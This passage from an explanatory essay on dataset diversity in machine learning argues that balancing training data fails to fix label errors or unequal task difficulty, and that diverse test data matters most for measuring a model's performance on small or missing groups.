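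Head counts also don't reveal the errors in target labels discussed earlier. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and doctors recorded it for 90 of the men and 70 of the women. A model that learns to reproduce the records perfectly will miss 10 men and 30 women. Adding more women's records with the same rate of missed diagnoses wouldn't help. Rolf and colleagues argue more generally that collecting more data is unlikely to fix a problem in what the data measure.

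Finally, the task may be harder for one group, which can take two forms in the formula of Rolf and colleagues. If the error that no amount of data removes, $\delta_g$, is 5% for one group and 15% for another, a gap of 10 percentage points will remain whatever the mix. Alternatively, one group may need more examples. Suppose two groups are equally common in the population, $p$ is 0.5, and $\sigma_g^2$ is four times as large for one of them. The split with the lowest average error gives that group 72% of the records, which produces a diversity score of 0.86. Requiring a score of 1 would force an even split and raise the average error.

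Equal shares weren't the fairest in some cases, which Claucich and others, cited by Alloula and colleagues, attribute to unequal difficulty. The counts don't show which form of difficulty applies, but researchers can find out by training on more and more records from one group, as in the earlier test.

### Groups that nobody can test

Defenders of balanced datasets can reply that most of these experiments were possible only because the researchers had enough people from each group to test. Nobody can measure a performance gap for a group with no test cases. Developers often set aside part of a dataset for testing, as Bahiru and colleagues did, so a group missing from the dataset is also missing from the test. The model may then fail on every member of that group without lowering the published accuracy.

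The blank rows in the results by age are an example. With BalancedFace, Bahiru and colleagues could report that their model recognised 72% of women over 70 and 68% of girls under three, but they had no figures for these groups from the other two models. Balancing would have made it possible to measure recognition in these groups even if it had improved no one's results.

Very small groups have almost the same problem. If 20 of 10,000 people belong to a group and the developers keep 15% of the data for testing, the test set will include about three of them. With three people, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This is another reason to require a minimum number of records per group.

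Some evidence also comes from practice. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their test of commercial programs, companies collected more data from the groups their programs had served badly. According to Rolf and colleagues, errors for those groups fell, and overall accuracy often rose too. The companies may also have changed their programs in other ways, but they knew which groups to focus on because the test included enough darker-skinned women.

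This is a strong argument for diverse test data, but a weaker one for diverse training data. A developer whose training dataset has no one over 70 can still test the model on a separate dataset that includes them, such as one with self-reported ages. If the model works well for people over 70, the gap in the training data did little harm, and if it doesn't, the developer has a specific reason to collect more data from them. Alloula and colleagues worry that others could misuse findings like theirs to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups, but a developer who has never tested a model on a group has no grounds for saying that the group's data isn't needed.
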